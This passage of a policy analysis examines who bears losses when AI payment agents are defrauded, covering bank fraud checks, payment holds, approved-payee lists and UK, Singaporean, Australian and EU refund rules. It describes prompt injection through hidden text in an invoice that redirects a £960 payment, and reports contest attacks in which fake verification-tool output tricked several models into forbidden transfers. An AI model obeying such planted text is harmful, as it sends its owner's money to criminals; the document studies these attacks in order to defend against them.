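In a dispute, the parties can use AP2's two mandates and the receipts to reconstruct what the user approved, what the merchant offered and what the payment companies accepted. This could distinguish several kinds of failure. If the closed mandate breaks a limit in the open one, whoever should have checked it made a mistake. If every limit holds but the goods never arrive, the seller is the one to investigate.

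But the mandates do not record why the agent made its choice. The signed cart shows that the agent bought the £115 shoes, but does not show that it had read a false claim about the £80 pair. To keep evidence of that claim, the agent's provider would also need to save the listing. The owner could then show that the seller had lied, which matters under any refund rule that depends on fraud.

Finding the records may also be difficult. AP2 hides the list of purchases from payment companies to protect privacy, so only the agent and the merchant are sure to hold the Checkout Mandate. If the merchant is a criminal, the agent's owner depends on the agent's copy. AP2's specification leaves open how long anyone must keep these records and how a bank would obtain them.

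EMVCo, which manages technical standards for chip cards, has asked for comments on a draft framework for agents' card payments that would address part of this problem. According to PYMNTS's *EMVCo Framework Targets Consumer Intent in Agentic Payments* (2026), the framework would let companies involved in a payment see what the consumer authorized, information that merchants, card issuers and networks do not routinely exchange today.

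## Spending limits, payment holds and fraud detection

Banks can stop some fraudulent payments even when the payer believes the criminal. They score outgoing payments for risk, delay suspicious ones and look for accounts that receive stolen money. The owner of a paying agent can add a spending cap and a list of approved payees, which software enforces even if the agent has been manipulated. Most of these safeguards are better at stopping redirected payments than payments to dishonest payees. A human review can also cost far more than the tiny payments some agents make.

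### How a bank scores a payment

A bank's software estimates how likely a payment is to be fraudulent by comparing it with the customer's past behavior and with known frauds. The result is a risk score. If a customer who usually sends £50 to friends sends £5,000 to a new payee at 3 a.m., the amount, the payee and the time each raise the score, though none of them proves fraud. A high score can lead to a warning, questions or a delay.

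Frontier Economics asked firms what they had done about outgoing APP fraud since April 2023, and the most common change was better monitoring. Twenty firms had expanded their own monitoring systems. Many also bought outside data, including data on risky receiving accounts and how customers handle their devices. About 12 firms had increased direct contact with customers, sometimes through specialist teams that try to make a victim reconsider, which interviewees called "breaking the spell".

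Banks stopped 70p of every £1 of attempted unauthorized fraud in 2025, according to UK Finance. An unfamiliar device may reveal a thief, but that clue is missing when the real customer logs in.

### Which signals remain when software pays

A person following a criminal's instructions may hesitate or type differently from usual, and some banks look for such signs. An agent that sends a payment order through a software connection produces no typing or hesitation for the bank to check. One firm told Frontier Economics that it already struggled to control payments from outside apps because it could not see some of the main risk indicators. Agents that pay through a payment initiation service are likely to cause the same problem.

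When an agent makes the payment, the bank can still see the amount, the payee, the timing of recent payments and any information it holds about the receiving account, but some of these signals mean something different. A payment at 3 a.m. is odd for a bookkeeper but normal for software. But an agent that pays the same six suppliers each month probably pays more predictably than most people, so a new account number should stand out more.

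*Securing Agentic Commerce Through Behavior-Aware Fraud Detection and Cybersecurity* (Ogunsusi, 2026) tested risk scoring on artificial card transactions, with 1,422 simulated agents and five kinds of attack added. The transaction amount was the most useful signal. The system detected more than 99% of four kinds of attack, which included impersonating a trusted agent and spending outside an agent's permitted scope. It detected only 72% of the fifth kind, in which an attacker manipulates or takes over a legitimate agent, and it automatically approved 27% of those payments. This kind is the closest to prompt injection because the agent's credentials are genuine.

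The system also stopped 1.03% of genuine payments, which is a lot when fraud is rare. If scams were as common among agents' payments as among Faster Payments (about 90 per million), a system with that false-alarm rate and a 72% detection rate would catch about 65 scams in every million payments and stop about 10,300 genuine ones, or 158 for each scam caught. Real rates could differ a good deal because Ogunsusi simulated both the agents and the attacks.

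### The power to delay a suspicious payment

A UK bank must normally deliver a payment by the end of the next business day. Since 30 October 2024, HM Treasury's *The Payment Services (Amendment) Regulations 2024* (2024) have let the sending firm wait until the end of the fourth business day if it suspects fraud. The power covers authorized payments in sterling within the UK, but not card payments or others that the payee initiates. The firm must meet several conditions:

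- It has reasonable grounds to suspect that someone other than the payer committed fraud or dishonesty that led to the payment order.
- It establishes those grounds by the end of the business day after it receives the order.
- It uses the delay to contact the payer or another relevant party, such as the police or the receiving firm, and waits no longer than it needs to.
- It tells the payer about the delay, the reasons and any information it needs, by the end of the business day after it receives the order, unless telling the payer would be unlawful.

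If a bank receives an order on a Monday, it has until the end of Tuesday to establish its grounds and until the end of Friday to decide whether to pay, assuming no public holidays.

The Financial Conduct Authority's *Guidance for firms that enables a risk-based approach to payments* (2024) states that an unusual payment is not necessarily suspicious. Suspicion must have a factual basis and be more than speculation. Banks' duty to treat payment initiation services equally also applies to holds, so a bank could not hold a payment simply because it arrived through one of these services.

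The power to delay payments fits deceived agents better than the refund rule does. The refund rule requires that a criminal deceived a consumer, while the power to delay requires only that the order followed someone else's fraud or dishonesty. Hidden text in an invoice would qualify. However, the power applies only to authorized payments, and it is unclear whether an agent's payment to a criminal is authorized.

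A delay may also work better when a criminal has manipulated an agent than when one has deceived a person. When a bank calls a victim of a romance scam, the victim may trust the criminal more than the bank. The owner of the invoice agent has never heard the criminal's story. If the bank asks whether Hartley Print now uses an account in the name of J. Mason, the owner has no reason to defend the payment and can call the supplier. But the bank has to ask through a channel the agent does not control, or the agent might answer from the criminal's text.

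The bank would probably need a mismatched name or a warning about the receiving account to have grounds to delay an ordinary £960 payment.

### Looking for mule accounts

The receiving firm can look for fraud without knowing anything about the payer. Suppose J. Mason's account is two weeks old, receives money from several unrelated businesses and sends it on within minutes. That pattern looks the same whether the criminal deceived bookkeepers or agents, so methods for finding mule accounts should work for agent payments with little change.

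Firms told Frontier Economics that they had tightened checks on new customers, monitored incoming payments more closely and frozen suspicious accounts faster. Some use information from scam-baiting, in which people pose as victims to learn which accounts criminals use. A receiving firm must normally make money available to its customer immediately. The Financial Conduct Authority considers that the firm may hold the money back if releasing it would break laws on money laundering or terrorist financing, or if the firm needs information from others to find out whether it would.

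These efforts recover a modest share of the money. Under the refund rule, receiving firms returned 16% of the value of claims and at least some of the money in 28% of cases. The rate by value was 19% for scams reported by large members of the old refund code and 5% to 6% for those reported by small firms, perhaps because larger firms alert the receiving firm faster. Frontier Economics had no earlier figures for comparison, so it is unclear whether recovery has improved.

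Each firm sees only part of the criminals' network. A small firm told Frontier Economics that fraudsters it had blocked kept coming back through accounts at other institutions. BIS Innovation Hub's *Project Hertha*, a joint experiment with the Bank of England, tested whether analyzing data from a whole payment system would help. It used artificial data on 1.8 million accounts and 308 million transactions. Finextra's *Bank of England tests AI to spot real time payment fraud* reports that the analysis helped participating firms find 12% more illicit accounts, with a 26% improvement for unfamiliar patterns of crime. These gains are useful but not transformative, and a real system would raise legal and practical problems that the project did not examine.

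### Caps, approved payees and fixed rules

An agent's owner can also set fixed rules that restrict what the agent can do. These rules can limit payments to approved payees, cap spending per payment or per month, and require anything else that ordinary software can check, such as a valid purchase order number.

These rules, like the limits in a signed mandate, need to operate outside the language model, where hidden text cannot override them. The model can only submit a payment request, which a separate program checks against the rules before paying or refusing.

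### The same attacks with and without a fixed check

In *APort Vault*, Uchibeke (2026) measured how much difference this kind of check makes. The attacks came from a public contest with a $6,500 prize pool, in which people tried to talk a payment agent at a simulated bank into sending money to forbidden recipients. Uchibeke replayed the contest's 4,371 usable attack attempts, from 1,128 sessions, on 14 models from eight companies, including GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1. In one design, the bank carried out whatever transfer the model requested, while in the other, a fixed check first compared each request with the rules.

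The contest had five levels. Levels 2 to 4 are the fairest comparison, because their rules banned payments to anyone except one to three approved recipients.

| Levels 2 to 4 | Model alone | With the fixed check |
|---|---|---|
| Test runs | 76,842 | 69,297 |
| Runs in which the model requested a payment | 28,543 | 25,527 |
| Runs with a completed payment | 28,521 | 25,370 |
| Runs with a payment to a forbidden recipient | 140 | 0 |

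The test counted zero payments to recipients who were not on the list. This was expected, because the check blocks such payments, and any other result would have meant a fault in the software. The result does show that the check kept working while thousands of permitted payments went through. The check refused 187 of 25,640 requested transfers, 148 of them because of the recipient.

The models did fairly well on their own, sending money to a forbidden recipient in only 0.18% of runs, and five of the 14 never did. But a skilled attacker could do much better than the average contestant. All 140 failures came from 24 of the 790 sessions at these levels, and 67 came from a single session.

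In the most successful attacks, the attacker typed text that looked like output from the bank's own verification tool, as if the tool had already approved the recipient. These attacks caused 112 of the 140 failures and worked on seven models. A bookkeeper might similarly be fooled by a fake email from a colleague who claims to have confirmed the new bank details. The fixed check was unaffected because it looked up the recipient itself.

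The check still lets through any payment that the rules allow. Level 1 allowed payments of up to $50,000 to anyone, and the agent paid in 1,904 of 17,802 runs at that level despite the check. A business that sets a £1,000 cap but no list of payees has much the same weakness, because the cap limits each loss but the £960 can still go to any account in the country.

Even with a good list of approved recipients, a payment may be unjustified. In Level 4 runs without the check, attackers got the models to request a payment 79% of the time, nearly always to the approved recipient. The rules permitted documented payments to that recipient, and Uchibeke did not judge whether each one was legitimate. In a real business, an attacker could waste the owner's money by triggering payments the business doesn't owe, and a dishonest supplier already on the list could collect them.

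Uchibeke founded the company that develops the check, but this matters less than usual for the main result because the result comes from records of completed payments and he published the data. A more important limitation is that the contestants typed messages directly to the agent, whereas invoice fraud relies on text hidden in a document. The test also included no ordinary tasks, so it cannot show how often the check would block a genuine payment.

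### When the seller is exactly who it says it is

An approved-payee list offers little protection if an approved payee cheats. *Agentic Commerce Bench* (Srivastava and Paul, 2026) tests fraud detectors on twenty classes of fraud, using simulated purchases based on data from a real agent payment service. Six of the classes break a rule, for example by exceeding a spending limit or substituting a different payee. Another four spread the fraud over payments that each look acceptable, and four more concern the agent itself, for example when it follows an injected instruction.

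In the other six classes, the seller has the right web address and payment account, so it passes identity checks.

| Fraud by a genuine seller | How it works | Cases flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Overcharge | The seller takes 15% to 70% more than it quoted | 3% |
| Price discrimination | The seller charges this buyer more than others | 6% |
| Phantom fee | The seller adds a fee for nothing | 0% |
| Drip pricing | The seller adds charges in stages | 43% |
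| Retry farming | The seller gets the agent to pay again for the same request | 100% |
| Silent downgrade | The seller takes the full price but delivers a cheaper version | 4% |

The detectors also flagged 6.5% of honest sessions and blocked 0.9%. They flagged only 3% of overcharges, a lower rate than for honest sessions, so they were no better than guessing at detecting them. The same was true for eight of the twenty classes. Each class had only 23 to 46 cases, so small differences between classes mean little.

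Overcharging is hard to detect because honest sellers also change their prices. In the simulated traffic, 14.6% of honest purchases cost over 15% more than the quote. A strict price check like the one the Agent Money Benchmark's results seem to support could therefore block many genuine purchases from sellers whose prices change often. Repeat charges are much easier to catch. The detector could not tell dishonest repeat charges from accidental ones, but an owner would want to stop both.

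The detectors caught only 6% of payee substitutions, the class most like the £960 invoice. An approved-payee list is much better than statistical detection for this kind of fraud.

Catching more fraud means questioning more honest purchases. Srivastava and Paul found that the detectors caught 26% of the fraud when set to flag about 1% of honest sessions, and 69% when set to flag 20%. These figures depend on the simulation, and the payment service behind it had only six paying agents, one of which made 82% of the payments.

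### When a human review is worth the money

The median payment in Srivastava and Paul's data was $0.007. They assume that having a person review a payment costs $1, about 143 times the median payment. Reviewing such payments individually would lose money even if every flagged payment were fraudulent. At 10 cents a review, running the detectors would still cost 1.3 times the total value of the payments they protect. Srivastava and Paul suggest reviewing an agent once enough evidence has built up, instead of reviewing each payment.

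For the £960 invoice, by contrast, a £1 review would cost about 0.1% of the payment, and a £20 review, which might include a call to the supplier, about 2%. But most reviewed payments are legitimate, so the cost of catching one fraud includes the cost of all the false alarms. With 158 false alarms for each scam caught, a bank would carry out 159 reviews to save £960, at a total cost of £159 if each review cost £1 and £3,180 if each cost £20. The reviews would save more than they cost only if each cost less than about £6.

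A business can do better by reviewing fewer payments. If its agent requests a review only when a regular supplier's bank details change, a £20 review is worthwhile as long as at least one in 48 of those changes is fraudulent. It could be worthwhile at a lower rate too, because a criminal who succeeds once may send another invoice.

### What the safeguards cost honest payers

Each safeguard stops or delays some genuine payments, but good figures are scarce.

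| Safeguard | Genuine payments affected | Delay |
|---|---|---|
| Risk scoring | 1.03% stopped in Ogunsusi's simulation; 6.5% of sessions flagged and 0.9% blocked in Srivastava and Paul's | Until someone reviews the payment |
| Payment hold | No reliable UK figure | Up to the end of the fourth business day |
| Search for mule accounts | No reliable UK figure | Until the receiving firm finishes its inquiries |
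| Spending cap | Every bill above the cap | Until the owner approves it |
| Approved-payee list | Every first payment to a new payee, and every real change of bank details | Until the owner approves it; the automatic check takes about 0.05 seconds |

Delaying a payment can harm a business. One firm told Frontier Economics that holds could disrupt payrolls, supply chains and property purchases. RPC's *The Payment Services (Amendment) Regulations 2024* (2024), an official review of the government's impact assessment, rated the assessment fit for purpose only after revisions to address costs to businesses and other issues. The bank must cover interest and charges that result directly from a hold, such as a supplier's late fee, but not wider losses such as a missed investment. Larger businesses can agree with their bank that the power to delay payments will not apply to them, but consumers, very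 small businesses and charities cannot.

Freezing an account can do more harm than delaying a payment, because an innocent customer may lose access to all their money. One consumer organization described the effect of freezes and delays on a scam victim with very limited mobility who relied on online banking. However, the Financial Ombudsman Service reported relatively few complaints about delays, and one firm said it was stopping fewer genuine payments as its systems improved.

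An approved-payee list causes little trouble for a business that pays the same suppliers every month, but a strict one would block a shopping agent at every new shop. The owner of a shopping agent may prefer a low spending cap, which limits how much a dishonest seller can take but does not prevent the fraud.

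## Sharing the loss with platforms and AI developers

Under the UK reimbursement requirement, only payment firms share the cost of a refund. But many scams start with an advert, a social media post or a phone call, and when the scam manipulates an AI agent, the companies that built and sold the agent are also involved. Singapore, Australia and the EU have written rules under which a telecoms company or an online platform may also have to pay. They wrote these rules for human victims, so the effect on agents that make payments is uncertain.

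### Where scams begin

UK Finance complains of an "asymmetry of liability". Banks are the only sector that must refund victims, while it argues that other sectors profit from fraud on their platforms. Its figures show where victims said their APP scams began.

| Origin | Cases, 2022 | Cases, 2025 | Losses, 2022 | Losses, 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Online | 78% | 66% | 36% | 32% |
| Telecoms | 18% | 17% | 45% | 28% |
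| Email | 2% | 1% | 12% | 7% |
| Other | 1% | 5% | 3% | 8% |
| Unknown | 1% | 11% | 4% | 24% |

Online and telecoms scams together made up 83% of cases in 2025 but 60% of losses. Scams that start with a call or text tend to cause large losses, because criminals use calls and texts to pose as banks or the police.

The trend is hard to read because the "unknown" row grew. Excluding that row, the online share of losses rose from about 38% to 42%, while the telecoms share fell from 47% to 37%. UK Finance doesn't check individual cases, and victims don't always know where a criminal first found them. The figures still support the claim that most scams start outside the banks, but they don't show how many a platform could reasonably have stopped.

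UK Finance wants money from technology and telecoms companies. It also wants a law requiring online marketplaces to verify sellers and offer secure payment, and it wants Ofcom, the UK communications regulator, to impose tougher duties.

### The platforms' reply

Platforms argue that they neither hold nor move the money, that they are deceived too, and that they need information from banks to find the criminals. In October 2024 Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, announced a scheme in which UK banks report scams to it directly. It said a pilot with NatWest and Metro Bank had helped it remove 20,000 accounts linked to a concert ticket scam.

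Similarly, UK Finance reports that when it shared intelligence with a major platform, the platform detected 30% more fraudulent adverts. This supports the platforms' claim that they need the banks' data, but it also shows that they can catch more fraud than they do.

Platforms' incentive to prevent scams is disputed. In November 2025, Jeff Horwitz reported for Reuters on internal documents in which Meta projected that about 10% of its 2024 revenue would come from adverts for scams and banned goods. Meta called the estimate rough and overly inclusive. Even a much smaller share would give a platform some reason to tolerate doubtful advertisers.

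Under the UK's Online Safety Act, Ofcom can fine a platform company up to 10% of its worldwide revenue for failing in its duties on illegal content, including fraud. But the fines don't go to victims, and a bank that refunds a customer cannot use the reimbursement requirement to recover money from the platform that carried the advert.

### Singapore's list of duties

Singapore's Shared Responsibility Framework took effect in December 2024, through guidelines from its financial and telecoms regulators. It covers phishing, in which a criminal poses as a real organization, lures a customer to a fake website and uses the login details the customer types there to take money.

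The guidelines require banks and larger e-wallet companies to block high-risk actions for 12 hours after someone sets up a new digital security token, send real-time alerts, let customers report fraud and freeze their accounts at any hour, and watch for accounts that a thief is rapidly emptying. Telecoms companies must block text messages that use a sender name but don't come through an authorized channel, and filter out known phishing links.

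Liability for the loss then follows a fixed order. Suppose a phishing victim loses S$10,000. If the bank failed in any of its duties, it pays the whole amount, even if the telecoms company also failed. If only the telecoms company failed, it pays. If both met all their duties, the victim bears the loss.

The victim has to report the scam and supply the facts, but doesn't have to prove that anyone was careless. The companies investigate their own compliance, which is convenient for the victim but lets the companies decide first whether they owe anything. A victim who disagrees can go to a dispute resolution center or to court.

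This framework is much narrower than the UK rule. It excludes investment scams, romance scams and other payments that victims make themselves, so it would not have helped Fiona Philipp. The thefts it covers are mostly unauthorized payments, which UK banks must normally refund anyway. Online platforms have no duties under the framework, although other Singaporean laws regulate them.

### Australia's duties across three sectors

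Australia's Scams Prevention Framework Act 2025 covers many more kinds of scam. It allows the government to impose common duties on whole sectors, and the government chose to start with banks, telecoms companies and digital platforms that offer social media, direct messaging or paid search advertising. Companies in these sectors must take reasonable steps to prevent, detect and disrupt scams, share information about them, and respond to consumers who report them. The largest fines exceed A$50 million.

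Victims get no automatic refund. They can complain to the company, then to an external complaints body, or sue for damages. In court they must show that a company broke one of its duties and that the breach caused the loss. If several companies were at fault, each can be liable for its share.

This design is the only one of the four that could make a bank, a telecoms company and a platform all pay a victim for the same scam. But a victim rarely knows what a platform's advert filters missed or what the receiving firm knew about a mule account. For this reason, Australian consumer groups campaigned for a presumption in favor of refunds.

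The Act became law in February 2025, but its duties apply to a sector only once a minister designates that sector, and each sector also needs a detailed code. In November 2025 the Australian Treasury planned to phase in these steps from mid-2026 into 2027. As of December 2026, Australia therefore had no settled body of decisions on who pays for scam losses.

### The EU's new regulation

The European Parliament and the EU's member states provisionally agreed on a new Payment Services Regulation in November 2025. Its main rules apply only after a transition of more than a year, so victims could not yet rely on them at the end of 2026.

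The new refund right covers consumers deceived by someone posing as their own bank or payment firm. The consumer must report the fraud to the police and tell the firm, which must then refund the full amount unless the consumer took part in the fraud or was grossly negligent. The right does not apply when the criminal poses as a supplier or the tax office.

A platform that knew about fraudulent content and failed to remove it may have to compensate the firm that paid the refund. The victim deals only with the bank and doesn't have to investigate the platform. But a platform that nobody has warned owes nothing. The bank also has nothing to recover if it doesn't have to refund the victim, which would be the case for many fake shops and investments. The deal also requires the largest platforms to check that advertisers of financial services have permission to offer them.

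Another part of the deal may matter more for agents. According to the Parliament's summary, a payment that a fraudster initiates or alters will count as unauthorized, so the payment firm must refund it. The owner of a manipulated agent could argue that hidden text altered a payment's destination. The bank would answer that the fraudster altered an invoice, not the payment order the agent sent, and a court would have to decide.

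### Who could have stopped an agent's payment

An agent's payment passes through more hands than an ordinary bank transfer. The table shows what each party can usually see and change.

| Party | Can see | Can change |
|---|---|---|
| User | Their own instructions, and the payment afterwards | The agent's limits, approved payees and access to accounts |
| AI developer | How its model responds to hidden text in tests, and sometimes in real use | The model's training and built-in safeguards |
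| Company deploying the agent | The user's request, the documents the agent read and the payment it requested | The checks between the model and the bank, the records and the alerts |
| Shop or marketplace | Sellers' details, listings and complaints | Which sellers and agents it admits |
| Sending firm | The amount, the destination and the customer's past payments | Whether to delay the payment and contact the customer |
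| Receiving firm | The account holder's identity and the pattern of incoming money | Whether to open, restrict or freeze the account |

One company can fill several of these roles. Meta, for example, develops the Muse agent and offers it to consumers. In September 2026, Amazon announced that it was blocking Muse from its marketplace, around the time details emerged of a serious security flaw in the agent, according to the Russian news report *Крупные банки опасаются, что агенты искусственного интеллекта могут повысить риск мошенничества* (Darth Sahara, 2026).

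The deploying company is probably in the best position to prevent the loss on the £960 invoice, because it can compare the new account number with the supplier's old one before the bank receives an order. The AI developer can make the model harder to fool, but may not know that a customer has connected it to a bank account. Only the receiving firm can see who opened J. Mason's account.

PYMNTS's *Panel Weighs Who Pays When AI Agents Exceed Consumers’ Instructions* (2026) notes that a sending bank may know what a shopping agent spent without knowing what the shopper authorized. It would be hard to justify making the bank pay when an agent exceeds limits the bank was never told about.

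Card networks are trying to fill this gap. Visa's *Security and Trust* describes a process for vetting agents, separate identifiers for agents' purchases, and payment tokens that only one authorized agent can use. A bank could use the identifiers to apply different fraud checks to agents. Mastercard designed its Verifiable Intent records so that the parties to a dispute can confirm the details of a purchase without seeing everything else the customer asked for.

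The two networks are also working with the payment company Ant International on a shared "know-your-agent" protocol, according to *Payment giants battle the fear factor in agentic commerce* (Adams, 2026). The Payments Association's *Agentic commerce in UK retail* reports that all four global card networks have launched frameworks for agents, and that shops may have to choose between competing systems before a common standard emerges. These tools can show which agent made a purchase, but a false listing can still deceive a properly identified agent. They also don't cover invoices paid by bank transfer.

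### What the contracts say about losses

AI developers' standard terms leave most of the risk with users. For example, OpenAI's December 2024 terms for individual users outside Europe limited its total liability to the greater of $100 and what the user had paid for the service in the previous 12 months. Under that limit, someone paying $20 a month could recover at most $240, even if a court found that the company's failure had caused a much larger loss.

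Such limits aren't always enforceable. UK consumer law does not let a company exclude its duty to provide a service with reasonable care, and any limit on damages must be fair. A small business has less protection, but it can challenge an unreasonable limit in the company's standard terms if English law governs the contract. Either customer would still have to prove that the company was careless, which could be difficult because even a carefully trained model sometimes follows hidden text.

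Card rules give buyers a better way to recover their money when the seller is dishonest. If goods never arrive, the buyer's bank can often reclaim the payment from the seller's bank through the card network. UK law adds a separate right for credit card purchases of items costing more than £100 and up to £30,000, under which the card company shares the seller's liability for a breach of contract or a false statement. An owner whose agent used a credit card to buy a £200 printer that never arrived could rely on the seller's failure to deliver, without showing that anyone deceived a human.

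Even this protection depends on how the agent pays. If the agent puts money into a digital wallet and the wallet pays the shop, the card company may argue that it financed the wallet and not the purchase. The payment route would then matter more than whether an agent was involved.

US banks' terms generally make the customer liable for an agent's mistakes, so a customer could find that both the bank and the AI developer had disclaimed the same loss. After a symposium with banks, technology companies, merchants and consumer advocates, the Consumer Bankers Association, a US trade body, concluded that existing consumer protection rules have an "uncertain application" to agents' payments. It noted that the 1978 law limiting consumers' losses had given people the confidence to start using electronic payments. If so, unclear liability could slow the adoption of agents, so their developers have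 a commercial reason to accept some of the risk.

### What six banks asked for

On 22 September 2026, Bank of America, Capital One, ING, NatWest, Commonwealth Bank of Australia and its New Zealand subsidiary ASB published *Building Trust in Agentic Commerce*, a set of principles for shopping agents. They warned that the technology was advancing faster than consumer protection and that customers did not know who would help them if something went wrong, according to Reuters' *Int'l banks warn AI shopping bots raise scam, fraud and data-privacy risks* (2026).

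The banks planned to ask policymakers to require disclosure whenever an agent takes part in a transaction, more openness about how agents make decisions, and safeguards for customers' data. They also wanted customers and shops to be free to choose between agents, and wanted different systems to work together. They objected to agents that type card details directly into websites or steer users towards payment methods with weaker protection. Darth Sahara reports that they also expected shops to face more payment disputes, and that it would be less clear who is responsible when an agent exceeds its authority.

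The banks' most useful request was for a record of what the customer asked for, what authority the customer gave, and what happened before and after the payment (PYMNTS, *Banks Call for Audit Trail From AI Shopping Instructions to Payment Outcome*, 2026). Such a record would also help customers if they could get a copy.

The reported proposals would produce the evidence needed for any scheme that makes AI companies pay a share of losses, but they would not themselves require those companies to pay. Banks that already refund scam victims have an interest in collecting that evidence.

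### The £960 invoice under three designs

Suppose the microbusiness's agent follows the hidden text and sends £960 to J. Mason. The table shows the likely results in the UK, Singapore and Australia if Australia's duties are fully in force and nobody recovers the money. The amount is kept in pounds for comparison.

| Design and finding | Owner loses | Who pays the rest |
|---|---|---|
| UK, the agent's deception counts as the consumer's | £100 | Sending and receiving firms, £430 each |
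| UK, the payment counts as unauthorized | £0 | Sending firm, £960 |
| UK, neither refund rule applies | £960 | Nobody |
| Singapore | £960 | Nobody |
| Australia, no company broke a duty | £960 | Nobody |
| Australia, both payment firms equally at fault | £0 | Sending and receiving firms, £480 each |

The first UK result assumes that the sending firm deducts the full £100 excess, and the second that it deducts nothing. It has not been tested which of the three UK results is correct. In all three, the AI developer, the deploying company and the email provider pay nothing under the refund rules. The owner or a bank could try to sue them, but would need a separate legal claim.

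The result is clearest in Singapore, where the loss falls outside the framework because nobody entered login details on a fake website. That is true even if the bank failed in its duties. The result could change if the hidden text sent the agent to a copy of the bank's website, the agent typed in the owner's password, and a criminal then used it, which would be very close to ordinary phishing. But the framework describes a customer who gives away the details, and it is untested whether software can do that on the customer's behalf. If it can, and the bank had failed to send a payment alert, the bank would owe the full £960.

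In Australia, the owner would first have to show that this was a scam under the Act, which covers direct and indirect attempts to engage a consumer through deception. "Indirect" may cover a trick aimed at the consumer's software, but this too is untested. The owner would then need to find a company that had broken a duty. The receiving firm might have ignored earlier reports about J. Mason's account, or the sending firm might have failed to act on a name mismatch. The AI developer and the email provider, the two companies closest to the hidden text, would probably owe nothing under the Act, because AI developers are not among the first sectors it covers and email does not fit easily into its three kinds of platform.

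Regulators in the region may address these questions. Bacudo's *Asia payments group launches AI commerce working group* (2026) reports that the Emerging Payments Association Asia, an industry group, began a 12-month program on payments by AI agents in November 2026. The program covers six markets, including Singapore and Australia, and will produce nonbinding policy recommendations. Clifford Chance's *Roundtable on Agentic Payments and the Emerging Regulatory Landscape* (2026) records a similar debate over whether existing payment law can accommodate agents or has structural gaps.

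### Adding AI companies to the chain

Singapore's method would be easiest to extend to companies that deploy agents. A regulator could require them to check new bank details outside the language model, alert the owner through a channel the agent doesn't control, and keep the documents the agent read. These duties are specific enough for an ombudsman to check whether a company met them. No company could meet a duty to prevent all prompt injection, and a general duty to take "reasonable steps" would leave the owner arguing about the design of a system they cannot inspect.

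A fixed list gives a company little reason to do more than the list requires, and criminals can read it too. If every company complied and the agent still paid J. Mason, Singapore's order would leave the whole loss with the owner.

A regulator could avoid this by combining the list with the order of payment in the EU deal. The bank would refund the owner first, then recover the money from the deploying company if that company had skipped a required check. The owner would not have to work out which of six parties had failed. Banks would object to paying when neither they nor the deploying company had done anything wrong, but UK banks already refund deceived people even when the bank is not at fault.

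Pinsent Masons notes that the UK Treasury has proposed moving more of the detailed payment rules into the FCA's rulebook. This would make a list of duties easier to update as attacks change. Extending those duties to AI companies that the FCA does not regulate would be harder. The Treasury can already designate an outside technology provider as critical to the financial system, as Freshfields points out, but that power exists to protect financial stability, so a small company whose agent loses £960 at a time would be unlikely to be designated.

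## Whether a deceived agent should be treated like a deceived person

UK payment firms must refund most people and very small businesses that criminals trick into sending money. The case for giving the owner of a deceived agent the same protection has four premises:

1. Criminals get past a bank's identity checks the same way in both cases, by deceiving whoever or whatever decides to pay.
2. A loss should fall on the party that can prevent it most cheaply.
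3. Payment firms prevent more fraud when they have to refund it.
4. Those firms can also prevent the deception of agents.

If all four premises are true, the UK should extend mandatory refunds to payments by deceived agents. The consumer group Which? made much of the same case for human victims in its 2016 complaint, arguing that consumers would be better protected if banks faced different incentives. The premise about protecting agents is the most doubtful, because a bank usually cannot inspect the software its customer has chosen.

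### Is the deception the same?

Coyle (2026) points out in *When Artificial Intelligence Buys the Wrong Thing* that legal concepts such as deception and reasonable care are awkward to apply when software makes the mistake. The criminal's lie gets past the bank's checks even if, as a bank could argue, an agent has no beliefs and so cannot be deceived.

Sympathy is a better reason to treat the two cases differently. Scams against people exploit fear and loneliness, and many victims suffer long after the money has gone. The owner of a deceived agent may lose only money. This difference weakens the case for special treatment, such as waiving the £100 excess for vulnerable customers, but it does not justify refusing a refund, because the UK rule also protects small businesses whether or not their owners are distressed.

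Others object that the owner chose to use an agent. Payment Expert's *Why AI payments could trigger the next consumer crisis* compares this choice to lending a cousin the car keys, which means accepting the consequences of a crash. The article rejects the comparison because most consumers don't fully understand the system they are trusting. The comparison also leaves out the criminal, since an agent that follows hidden text is more like a cousin whom a thief tricks into handing over the car.

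The similarity extends only to fraud. Ashfords gives the example of an agent that misreads an update and pays a genuine invoice twice. Nobody deceived that agent, and a bookkeeper who made the same mistake would not get an APP refund either.

### Who can prevent the loss most cheaply?

The legal scholar Guido Calabresi developed the idea of the "cheapest cost avoider" in a 1970 book on accident law. He argued that the law should minimize the total cost of accidents and precautions against them by placing each loss on the party that can reduce this total most cheaply. That party then has a reason to take every precaution that saves more than it costs.

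The US judge Learned Hand had earlier proposed a simple test of whether someone was negligent. A precaution is worth taking if

*B* < *P* × *L*

where *B* is its cost, *P* is the probability of the harm it would prevent, and *L* is the size of the loss.

The table applies this test to an agent with a 1% chance each year of sending £960 to a criminal, an expected loss of £9.60. The costs and success rates are invented.

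| Precaution | Who takes it | Yearly cost | Fraud stopped | Loss avoided | Net saving |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Compare new bank details with stored ones | Company deploying the agent | £1 | 80% | £7.68 | £6.68 |
| Call the owner about suspicious payments | Sending firm | £4 | 50% | £4.80 | £0.80 |
| Approve every invoice by hand | Owner | £30 | 90% | £8.64 | −£21.36 |

The deploying company is the cheapest cost avoider here. Once it makes its comparison, the expected loss falls to £1.92, and adding the bank's calls would cost £4 to save about 96p. Requiring the owner's approval stops the most fraud but costs far more than it saves. Real costs will differ, but Solicitors Journal's *Agentic AI and the rewiring of payment regulation* notes that asking users to confirm every action removes much of the benefit of an agent.

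So the principle does not lead directly to refunds from banks. A defender of bank refunds could reply that it matters less which company pays first, because companies can bargain with each other. The economist Ronald Coase argued in 1960 that if bargaining cost nothing, the parties would arrange the cheapest precaution whatever the law said. A bank that had to refund the £960 would be better off paying the deploying company £1 to compare the bank details. A bank and a software company could plausibly make such a deal, but millions of customers could not each negotiate one, which is a good reason to protect the customer first and let the companies divide the cost.

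Some lawyers doubt that banks should second-guess payments at all. *First they came for the bankers* (2025), an article in the Australian legal magazine *QLS Proctor*, criticizes a UK ombudsman's decision about "Mr. C", a bank customer who kept withdrawing money despite repeated warnings. The ombudsman said the bank should refund everything after the ninth withdrawal. The article argues that this directly contradicts *Philipp v Barclays*, although an ombudsman does not simply apply the law as a court would.

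This objection is weaker when an agent makes the payment. Stopping Mr. C meant overriding his decision, whereas the owner of the invoice agent has made no decision about J. Mason's account. A bank that calls to ask about the account gives the owner a first chance to decide.

### Would refunds improve prevention?

Human victims' losses fell after the UK rule began, which is encouraging, but Frontier Economics could not determine how much of the fall the rule caused.

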